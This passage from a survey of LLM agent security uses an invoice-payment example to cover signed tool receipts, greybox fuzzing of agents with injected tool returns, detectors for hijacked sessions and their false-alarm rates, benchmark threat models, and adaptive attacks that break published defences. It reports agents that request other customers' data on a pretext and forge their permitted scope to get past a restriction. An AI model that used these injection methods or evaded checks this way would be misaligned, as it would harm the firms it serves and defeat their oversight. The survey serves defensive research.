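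Maloyan and Namiot report inconsistent results for attacks that spread between servers. They state that 8.7 per cent of these attacks succeeded against AttestMCP, but their comparison of isolation levels gives that figure for a strict ban on moving data between servers, under which agents completed only 61.8 per cent of tasks. By default, AttestMCP asks the user instead, and with that setting 31.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4 per cent of tasks.

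The agent's own software can also sign records of tool calls. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs each call creates a signed receipt with fingerprints of the input and output. The model does not have the key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that never happened. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) also signs a receipt for each call, but its software will not sign the model's prose or untrusted text from a tool. The receipt therefore shows that a tool returned certain text, not that the text is true. Neither system would stop an invoice archive from returning a false account number, and the receipt would accurately record that number.

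### Who sent it and whether it is true

A signature on a tool's code has the same limit as one on its replies. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that reads text from scanned documents. It did its advertised job, but it also kept a confidential document from an earlier call and hid it in a later request to an approved outside service.

Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic restricts which files and internet addresses a tool can use. It blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address in the four configurations that enforced these limits in the operating system's kernel, and none in the other three. It missed a hidden transfer in every trial of all seven configurations. The researchers also generated 91 variants of the attack. A list of approved addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server and none of the 20 that used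 an approved address.

Aun and colleagues limit what the tool receives. Each call runs in a fresh copy of the program, which gets only the data that its destination may see. If a call involves destinations with different permissions, each destination gets its own copy. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the weaker defences they compared leaked in 5.9 to 74.5 per cent of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The defence addresses only leaks, so a tool could still return false information.

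In the Harlow Printing errand, the firm could use every defence in this section and still lose its money. Suppose an intruder has taken over the invoice archive, including its signing key. The archive's description has not changed, its certificate is valid, and it signs an invoice that contains a false account number. The model copies the number into a payment call. The provider signs the call, the router delivers it unchanged, and the agent's software verifies the signature and sends the payment.

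A signature would help more if it came from the original source of the information. Harlow Printing could sign its own invoices, and the archive would only store them. An intruder could still withhold an invoice or return an old one, but could not change the account number without invalidating the signature. The firm would need to get Harlow's public key from somewhere other than the archive. This works for documents with a clear author, such as invoices and contracts, but is harder to apply to search results or weather reports, where the service selects or produces the information itself and nobody else has signed it.

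## Testing and monitoring agents through their tool calls

Signatures cannot expose a tool service that signs false data, but the firm that owes money to Harlow Printing still has a record of what its agent requested, what the tools returned and what the agent did next. A gray-box attacker in the tool channel sees part of the same record. The firm can use this record to test the agent before deployment, by feeding it hostile tool returns and watching which calls follow, and to monitor it afterwards, by searching the logs of real sessions for signs of an attack.

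### Greybox fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many inputs, most of them random alterations of earlier ones. A black-box fuzzer detects only whether the program failed. A gray-box fuzzer also records part of what the program does, usually which branches of the code ran. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further.

This helps to find faults that occur only when several conditions are met. Suppose a program crashes only on files that start with three particular bytes, and it checks the bytes one at a time. A random guess has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right. When the first byte is right, the program takes a new branch. A greybox fuzzer can detect this and move on to the second byte, so it needs only a few hundred tries per byte. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities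 in 1,000 open-source projects.

VeriGrey, a testing tool from Zhang and colleagues, tracks the sequence of an agent's tool calls and their arguments. Tracking code branches would reveal little about the agent's behavior, because the same software may run whether the model chooses to read a file or overwrite it. "Greybox" refers only to the tester's view of the tool calls, since the attacker is an outsider who plants content or controls a tool's replies.

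A test has a user task, such as paying an invoice, and a set of attacker goals. It runs as follows:

1. VeriGrey writes a plain injection for each goal, puts it in a tool return, runs the agent and records its calls.
2. It picks one of the stored injections and decides how many variants to make. An injection earns one variant for causing a call to a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new overall sequence.
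3. A language model writes each variant after reading the failed text and the calls that followed it. It tries to make the attacker's goal look like a necessary part of the user's task, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging.
4. VeriGrey runs the agent on each variant. It reports the variant if the attack succeeds, and stores it for further changes if the attack fails but the sequence of calls is new.
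5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches every goal or runs out of budget.

Suppose the attacker wants the firm's supplier list. After one injection, the agent fetches the invoice and pays it as usual. After another, it also opens the supplier list but doesn't send it anywhere. A black-box tester would record both injections as failures. VeriGrey would keep the second and make three variants of it, because it led the agent to a new tool, a new step and a new sequence.

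### What VeriGrey found

Zhang and colleagues ran VeriGrey on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, with up to 100 agent runs per task. They measured the percentage of attacker goals reached at least once:

| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 70.7 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6 | 81.7 | 14.1 |

The summary of the VeriGrey paper describes the GPT-4.1 result as "33% additional efficacy", but VeriGrey reached 88 per cent more goals than the baseline. Because a goal counts as reached after one success in up to 100 runs, these figures are weak evidence of how often a single injection works.

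Context bridging accounts for most of the gain. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey reached 59.6 per cent of goals without the feedback from tool calls and 44.0 per cent without context bridging. The feedback mattered most for the hardest goals, which often take many steps. Without the feedback, VeriGrey's success rate on these goals fell from 43.3 to 21.6 per cent.

The baseline may also be weaker than the best black-box tester. Zhang and colleagues modelled it on AgentVigil, whose code was not public at the time. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tester that scores each injection by how often it succeeds and whether it succeeds on tasks where earlier ones failed, whereas the baseline stores every variant and alters each one once. AgentVigil had a 71 per cent success rate on AgentDojo, but with a different model and measure, so it is unclear how much better VeriGrey is than AgentVigil.

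A weak tester can make a defence look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues added four defences to GPT-4.1 and tested it on a third of the AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the percentage of attacker goals reached and, in the last column, the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack.

| Defence | Baseline | VeriGrey | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 69.7 | 85.0 |
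| Repeating the user's request after each tool return | 17.4 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| Marking tool returns as data | 36.4 | 67.6 | 81.0 |
| Trained injection detector | 5.2 | 21.6 | 50.4 |
| Allowing only tools chosen before the task starts | 12.8 | 17.4 | 81.7 |

Repeating the user's request seems to stop more than half of the baseline's attacks but hardly affects VeriGrey's. Restricting the tools worked best against VeriGrey and only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed.

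VeriGrey also reached nine of ten attacker goals in Gemini CLI, compared with six for the baseline. Three of the nine successful attacks exploited Gemini CLI's command line, which can reach the rest of the computer even though many of its tools can work only inside the project folder. With restricted tools, VeriGrey reached five goals and the baseline three. The test used a single user task and let the agent act without asking for approval.

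In a third test, Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious skills, which are packages of code and instructions, from the public registry for the personal assistant OpenClaw. Only one of the original skills got the assistant to misbehave. After VeriGrey rewrote them, all ten succeeded with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. This test had no black-box comparison.

Zhang and colleagues limited each AgentDojo task to 100 agent runs, each half of the Gemini CLI test to 50 and each OpenClaw skill to 20. The AgentDojo comparison could therefore take up to 9,700 runs for each model and method. They kept the Gemini CLI test short because of the cost of each run, but they don't report any costs in money.

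ChainFuzzer (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) is another greybox tester, but it also reads the tools' source code. It looks for functions that could do serious harm, such as those that run commands, and works backwards through the tools that could supply their input. It then rewrites its request until the agent calls those tools in the right order. It found 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of them involving more than one tool, in 19 of 20 open-source agent applications. It found 3.02 vulnerabilities per million tokens, so it used about 120 million tokens in total. The attacker in these tests can also be the agent's own user, so the number of vulnerabilities can't be compared with VeriGrey's results.

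### Watching real sessions

Testing can find failures before deployment, but passing the tests does not prove that an agent is safe. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) studies a passive monitor for MCP traffic. The monitor reads the tool names, arguments and returns of a finished session and classifies it as normal or attacked. It does not need access to the model, but it cannot block anything, so it could flag the Harlow payment only after the money had left the account.

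Zavrak compared metadata features with content features. The metadata features were the tool's name, the length of its return and a number computed from the arguments. The content features were sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, computed from the arguments and returns.

The models included three graph neural networks, which treat each call as a point linked to the calls before and after it and to later calls that reuse its return value. Zavrak also tested a neural network without these links and four older methods, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

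The main data came from the RAS-Eval benchmark, with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. The attacker changed both the inputs and outputs of tools in 81.9 per cent of the attacks, only the outputs in 11.1 per cent, and only the inputs in 7.2 per cent.

Zavrak scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best graph network scored 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. XGBoost scored 0.975 with content, so the links between calls added little. XGBoost caught 92.7 per cent of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1 per cent of normal ones. On ATBench, a second benchmark with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it caught 64.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 27.4 per cent.

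The mix of attacks in RAS-Eval may make detection look easier than it is. In one test run, the best graph network caught 86.9 per cent of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, 81.8 per cent of those that changed only outputs, and 36.8 per cent of those that changed only inputs. A router that rewrites only the account number in a payment call would be an attack of the last kind. If the three kinds had been equally common, the network would have caught about 69 per cent of attacks overall instead of 82.

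### Why test scores can mislead

The way researchers divide data between training and testing can change the score a great deal. RAS-Eval has only 80 tasks. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both sets, so a model can learn which tools go with attacks on that task without learning to recognise attacks in general. Zavrak measured the effect with one of the graph networks:

| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, separate tasks |
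|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Separating the tasks does not remove every shortcut. The normal sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacks targeted one, glm-4-flash, so a detector that reads content might partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak found no sign of this in the metadata but could not rule it out for the content.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested whether detectors work outside the benchmark they were trained on. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs. All five scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself.

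The best detectors had mostly learned the wording of the AgentDojo benchmark, where five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6 per cent of hijacked sessions and in none of the normal ones. On AgentDrift, some detectors relied on a feature that attackers control. Changing that feature cut one detector's detection rate from 77.1 to 3.3 per cent.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, did much better on AgentDojo, scoring 0.93 without training on either benchmark. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Meta had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so the score may overstate how well it works in general. Abbasi and colleagues gave AlignmentCheck the agent's tool calls but not what the tools returned, so it would probably approve a payment to a falsified account.

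Mistakes in grading can distort results too. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their own experiment on poisoned tool descriptions. Their grading program could record a successful attack only if the description was poisoned, so identical behaviour with a clean description counted as harmless. Regrading reclassified 58 supposed attacks or attempted attacks as ordinary completed tasks and left four cases of real misbehaviour. The experiment's 10,200 runs also contained only 180 distinct requests, and repeating a request always gave the same result.

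Some harm never appears in the tool-call record. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, describe a script that secretly creates a folder, which a later step deletes before the task ends. The log records only that the agent ran the script, and a check of the computer afterwards finds nothing wrong. Their newer version of RAS-Eval therefore checks selected files and other conditions while the agent is working.

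### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the firm's agent makes 10,000 tool calls and an attacker alters ten of them. Suppose also that a detector catches 92.7 per cent of altered calls, the rate XGBoost achieved for whole sessions, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The expected numbers are:

| | Altered calls | Unaltered calls |
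|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.27 | 99.9 |
| No alarm | 0.73 | 9,890.1 |

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

$$\frac{9.27}{9.27 + 99.9} = 0.085$$

About nine of the 109 alarms are real, or 8.3 per cent. Catching all ten altered calls would raise that share only to 9.1 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent.

At XGBoost's actual false-alarm rate of 7.1 per cent, only 1.3 per cent of the alarms would be real. In RAS-Eval, where 86 per cent of sessions are attacks, the same detection and false-alarm rates mean that 98.8 per cent of alarms are real. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test data in published evaluations of such detectors, and that none of the evaluations varied this share.

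Their own measurements show the same effect. At an attack rate of 2 per cent, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one. Its precision was 11.7 per cent if all the normal sessions were routine, and 3.9 per cent if all were harmless sessions that resembled attacks. AlignmentCheck's precision on AgentDojo was 9.6 per cent with an open model and 32.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, its precision with Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell to 5.4 per cent.

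Low precision may still be acceptable to a small firm. At 300 calls a day, the 109 alarms would arrive over about a month, or roughly three a day, and someone could check each against the firm's own records. A company handling a million calls a day would get almost 11,000 alarms daily at the same rates.

Either could reduce the number by monitoring only the calls that can do serious harm. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were payments and all ten alterations affected payments, a detector limited to payments would raise about nine real alarms and one false alarm.

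## Which attacks agent defences assume away

Every defence relies on something the attacker cannot tamper with, such as a list of approved accounts or a log that has not been altered. Papers on agent security therefore draw a trust boundary between the components they assume can be trusted and the rest. Their results apply only to attackers who control none of the trusted components. A paper can also leave out an attack by not counting the resulting damage as a failure.

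### What each paper trusts

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker write text into the emails, files and web pages that an agent's tools return, but assumes the tools themselves work as intended. Many later papers give the attacker the same ability. In one *AgentDojo* task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and the attacker tries to get as much money as possible sent to their own account.

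CaMeL, a 2025 defence, works out the steps of a task from the user's request and labels each value with its source. It trusts the request, the labels, and the rules about which values may go into which tool calls.

In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) treat tools that connect to third-party services as untrusted and accept that an attacker may take control of the model during a task. But they assume that whatever a tool retrieves reaches the agent unaltered, which rules out tampering on the network. They also exclude attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, such as a wrong summary of an email, because their defence works by blocking tool calls.

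*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes an attacker who "controls content, not code". This attacker can write anything the model reads, including text returned by earlier tool calls, and may steer the model completely. The attacker cannot change the tools, the agent software or the operator's policy.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, assume an attacker who can choose every tool call and its arguments, send forged requests to the tool server, and use a valid low-privilege account. The attacker cannot forge signatures, obtain the database password or run code on the server. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes a similar attacker, a compromised model that always obeys and floods the user with requests for approval. This paper assumes that the tools' code and the channel through which a person approves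 actions can be trusted.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats both the model and the remote tool server as untrusted. Its design analyses a tool's code and wraps risky operations in small sandboxes, so that a policy can, for example, prohibit the tool from writing outside one folder. The design assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine the server runs on.

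*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection more broadly than most papers. Content counts as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, even if it contains no instruction. A buyer who quotes a false refund policy is an attacker by this definition, because buyers do not set the shop's policy. The paper's tests leave out lies about matters within the source's own authority. It classes these as misinformation, which "ordinarily requires independent evidence to detect".

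| Work | What the attacker may control | What it trusts or excludes | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Text in data that tools return | Tools, agent software, user | The attacker's chosen action happens |
| CaMeL | Data from untrusted sources | User's request, source labels, policy | A value enters a tool call against the policy |
| Sequeira and Iqbal | Content from third-party tools; the model during a task | Agent software, network, user | The agent takes an action the user did not authorise |
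| Mellafe Zuvic | All text the model reads, and so its tool calls | Agent software, tools, operator's policy | A call outside the policy runs |
| *AgentSecBench* | Retrieved content and tool outputs | System prompt, defence code, parameters | A planted secret, override token or forbidden action appears |
| Baig and colleagues | Everything the agent does; forged requests to the server | Server code, database credentials, signing keys | The agent reads data its user may not see |
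| Adam and colleagues | The model; the tool server's code | User, policy, the server's host machine | A tool has an effect the policy forbids |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text from a vendor, buyer or other participant | Tools, agent software, other people's records | A chosen decision in the user's task goes wrong |

An attacker with great powers in the second column can still do harm that the last column leaves out. The attacker that Baig and colleagues describe can put any text in front of the model, including a false account number. Their security goal concerns only whose data the agent can read:

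$$\text{Rows}(\sigma) \subseteq \bigcup_{t \in E(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

Here σ is any series of tool calls made for user p, E(p) is the set of customers whose data p may see, and Rows(t) is the data belonging to customer t. A payment to a thief would not violate this condition.

The definition of security in *AgentSecBench* leaves out false data in a less obvious way. It compares the agent's behaviour when a tool returns the attacker's output O with its behaviour when the tool returns a harmless output O₀. The agent is secure if the probability of a forbidden result differs by at most ε:

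$$\big|P(\text{bad} \mid O) - P(\text{bad} \mid O_0)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } L(O) = L(O_0)$$

L is the information that the policy allows the agent to use. A firm that wants its invoices paid has to let the agent use the account number on the invoice, which makes the number part of L. A record with a different number therefore has a different L, so the condition does not limit what the agent does with that record.

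### A false account number in a valid record

Suppose the firm's agent requests Harlow Printing's bank account number from the invoice archive. An intruder who controls the archive returns a correctly formatted record with an account number ending in 6620 instead of 4471. This is data falsification, because the record contains no instruction. Zhang and colleagues would call it misinformation, because the firm has chosen the archive as its source for account numbers.

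An injection detector would not flag the record, because it looks for text meant to direct the agent. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web agents, found that some detectors identified explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely failed on attacks that contained none. A detector could flag an unfamiliar account number only by checking it against a list of known accounts, and that check would work just as well without the detector.

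CaMeL separates the plan from the data, so the archive cannot add steps to the task. In this task, it would fix the plan at the start as fetching the account number and then paying the invoice. If the record also told the agent to email its supplier list to a stranger, the plan would stay the same. A false account number would still redirect the payment, because the plan sends the money to whatever account the archive supplies.

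Provenance rules restrict a value according to its source, so the outcome depends on how the firm labels the archive. If the firm trusts the archive as a source of account numbers, the false number goes through. If it does not, the rule blocks both the false number and the true one, and the agent cannot pay anyone whose details it has to look up. When Zhang and colleagues ran CaMeL with rules that accepted recipients and amounts only from trusted fields, attacks succeeded in 1.3 per cent of runs, but with no attacker present the agents completed only 13.3 per cent of their tasks, compared with 95.3 per cent without the defence.

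Agent-Sentry combines provenance with two other checks, and the payment would probably pass all of them:

1. A classifier compares the call with earlier legitimate runs, using the order of the calls and the source of each argument. Honest payments also start with a lookup in the archive, so the classifier may allow this one immediately.
2. If the classifier is unsure, an allowlist approves known values from trusted sources. The number ending in 6620 is new, but that does not block the payment. It only sends the call on to the last check.
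3. A language model judges whether the call fits the user's request. The user did ask the agent to pay Harlow Printing, and the judge has no evidence that the account belongs to someone else.

An authorization gate would stop the payment if the firm had listed its suppliers' accounts. Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, checks each call after the model issues it and before the tool executes it. The operator sets limits, including which tools the agent may use, which accounts it may pay and how much it may spend, and ScopeGate refuses anything not expressly allowed. In a demonstration, the agent framework LangChain, on its default settings, executed a call that changed a shop's payout account to the attacker's. ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on its list.

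The gate's decision doesn't depend on why the model chose a number, so it works against an archive that returns false data, even though the paper counts tools among the trusted components. But ScopeGate checks each argument separately, so it would allow a payment for Harlow's invoice to another approved supplier, or an inflated payment below the spending limit. When Harlow changes banks, the gate will block legitimate payments until someone updates the list. If that person copies the new number from the archive, the intruder's account will be on the list. Mellafe Zuvic excludes this case by requiring that the list come only from data the operator controls and never from a model's output.

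A signature made by the archive would verify, and only one made by Harlow Printing itself would expose the change.

Checking an independent record, such as last year's payment to Harlow, also reveals the false number, and a gate's list is one way to enforce that check. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, similarly relies on trusted data that the attacker cannot edit. The attacker can write tickets, alerts and chat messages claiming that a change has approval, but a dangerous call counts as safe only if the trusted data confirms approval for that tool, device, software patch and time.

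If the firm has never paid Harlow before, it has no such record. Someone would have to confirm the number another way, for example by calling Harlow on a phone number that did not come from the archive.

### Benchmarks that only insert text

In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), the attacker can insert instructions at a set place in a document, message or tool result but cannot edit, delete, replace or reorder the original content. The attacker therefore cannot change an existing number, such as 4471 to 6620. An agent could resist every attack in the benchmark and still copy every false number a service returned.

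Zhang and colleagues measured how much defences depend on the attacker giving instructions. They built 90 cases, each with an ordinary task and a fixed harmful outcome. In one, the agent settles a dispute over a damaged item, and the buyer wants a refund of $1,074.99 although the shop's order record allows only $899.99. The researchers varied what the buyer wrote to get this refund. In one version the buyer demanded it, and in another stated as a fact that the authorised refund was $1,074.99. In other versions the buyer cited a false rule, warned of false consequences, claimed that the system could not process a smaller refund, or reinterpreted the correct figure.

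The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five models, for demands and for false facts. It also gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked. Among the less familiar defences, DRIFT's filter removes suspicious passages from tool returns, Progent checks calls against a policy written by a language model, and ARGUS allows a call only if the request or evidence that appears sound supports it.

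| Defence | Demand | False fact | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Repeating the user's request | 6.3 | 15.8 | 98.5 |
| DRIFT's filter | 2.4 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
| Progent | 12.4 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| ARGUS | 8.1 | 12.3 | 78.9 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

DRIFT's filter let through 2.4 per cent of demands, a fifth of the rate for false facts, so a benchmark made up only of demands would have shown only the lower rate. In runs with two of the models, the filter completely removed 78 to 85 per cent of demands but only 26 to 34 per cent of false facts and misreadings of correct facts. The gap remained when the researchers reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect.

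Progent hardly helped, because these attacks use tools that the task needs and change only a value such as the amount. CaMeL's rates are low partly because its agents do so little, which leaves fewer actions, such as refunds, for an attack to alter.

Even these false facts are easier to catch than the archive's, because in each case the user's request specifies which source settles the question, and the attacker cannot alter that source. An agent that checks the order record will find $899.99, but the agent that asks the archive for Harlow's account has no other record to check.

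The wording of the user's request also affects results. Sequeira and Iqbal observe that in the tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, the agent gets sensitive values only from untrusted sources. They wrote about 30 times as many prompts, some of which state those values directly. If the user says "pay account 4471", a defence can compare the tool call with the request. Agent-Sentry blocked more than 96 per cent of attacks on the new prompts and 94.3 per cent of successful injections on the original tasks. A firm that tells its agent to look up the account should not rely on the higher figure, because its requests are more like the original tasks.

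### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because designers can tune it to those attacks, sometimes unintentionally. Debenedetti and colleagues warned of this in 2024 and built AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many later papers still reported results on its original attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, choosing and tuning an attack for each. The attacks came from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time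 against most of the 12.

Two of the defences rely on the prompt, one by marking untrusted text and the other by repeating the user's request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant of the four detectors failed against 71 per cent of attacks. Another defence was built on the assumption that attackers would not know how it checked for tampering. Secrecy gave little protection, as the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without that knowledge and 95 per cent with it.

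The automated attackers had more feedback than many real attackers would have. The search used against the detectors received a confidence score for every attempt, which someone running a hostile tool server would not normally see. Shen and colleagues' search, which had no such feedback, never got past a trained detector.

The human participants had only limited feedback, though, and together they succeeded in every scenario. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a subset of these scenarios. Hundreds of people working on the same problem are a stronger opponent than one criminal, but attackers share methods, and a defence used by thousands of firms will attract many of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as part of a wider defence.

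Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, got similar results with more elaborate defences, including some that check each tool call. They studied why these defences failed and designed attacks to exploit the weaknesses. One kind exploited loose control over which tools and arguments an agent may use, and raised the success rate up to fourfold against some defences. Another exploited mistakes by the language models doing the checking, and raised it nearly fivefold.

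Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement have resisted attacks better. Mellafe Zuvic had a language model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, telling the model after each refusal why the call had been refused. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced. The evaluation used only one attacker with a small budget, and only ten harmless calls to test for false alarms.

Such checks can still fail because of bugs. While preparing a separate set of 48 attacks, Mellafe Zuvic found that an early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was not a valid number.

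### How much access is realistic

Researchers disagree about how much access a test should give the attacker. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) argue in *WASP*, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, that earlier tests either simplified the threat or gave the attacker "too much power". They point out that someone who controls a shop's checkout form can already collect customers' card numbers without hijacking an agent. In their benchmark, the attacker can do only what an ordinary website user can, such as open an issue on a code-hosting site or post in a forum.

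With these limits, agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but reached the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17 per cent. A test that counted an attack as successful at the agent's first wrong step would have greatly overstated the damage. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Evtimov and colleagues warn that more capable agents may complete more of the attacks they start.

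*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) applies the same principle to online shopping and limits the attacker to what a seller or reviewer can write. It argues that benchmarks that give attackers broader access measure "a substantially inflated threat surface" and are a poor guide for firms deploying agents. Ji and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have little computing power and know little about their target, so simple attacks built from templates are the most practical. Their own adapted attacks show how much a firm could lose if that assumption is wrong.

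Strict defences against unlikely attackers also interrupt legitimate work. The 13.3 per cent of tasks completed under CaMeL is an extreme case. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) points out that tests of single steps understate this disruption. If a defence wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless steps, one refusal ends the task, and refusals are independent, an agent has only a 36 per cent chance of reaching the end of a 20-step task (0.95²⁰). Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off blanket restrictions, such as a ban on all network access, as soon as these get in the way.

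The case for assuming strong attackers comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and has ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues apply this rule to agents because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They argue that a defence offers no real protection if an attacker can break it with a day's use of a group of graphics processors.

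Baig and colleagues add that no number of passed tests can rule out a failure. An agent that resists 300 out of 300 attacks could still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, which an attacker with access to thousands of sessions could exploit. They therefore assume that the attacker already controls the agent and look for protection that does not depend on the model.

The researchers tested this with agents whose users were entitled to see several customers' data but were working for only one. When the tool took the customer's number as an argument, agents with a plausible pretext asked for another customer's data in 26 of 41 trials. Each time, the server correctly found that the user was entitled to the data and supplied it. The researchers then removed the argument and had the server take the permitted scope from a verified credential, so that no tool call could request another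 customer's data. In 12 of 56 trials, agents got around this by forging the scope, which they could rewrite. The protection therefore required storing the scope where the agent could not change it, but not a more obedient model.

The assumption that a model is compromised is also more plausible for cheaper models, which firms are likely to use in large numbers. Mellafe Zuvic cites a test of 27 models in which the attacker presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3 per cent of trials on average, and the flagship models in 18.9 per cent.

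The checkout-page argument is convincing for many web attacks but weak for tool services. A shop's checkout page receives the card number directly, so its owner can steal the number without an agent. The invoice archive never handles the firm's money, so an intruder there can get it only if the agent or an employee pays the wrong account. Since the intruder also controls every record, a test that let the intruder only add comments would understate the danger.

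Even with a realistic attacker, a test can be too easy if the agent can complete the task without reading the attacker's text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) found this problem in one of WASP's tasks, where the agent could post a fixed comment on an issue without reading the issue's description, which contained the attacker's text. The paper replaced it with a task in which the right comment depends on the description.

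*AdvSim2Real* (2026) gives the attacker limited access but lets it respond to what the agent does. The attacker is a model that can insert one instruction into a simulated website during a task. The simulator shows the instruction as a notice that the page's author could plausibly have written, and softens or drops implausible requests, such as removing the whole site.

A firm could test its invoice agent in a similar way. The attacker could return any record the archive might plausibly send and could change tactics after each failure, but would see only the agent's requests to the archive.
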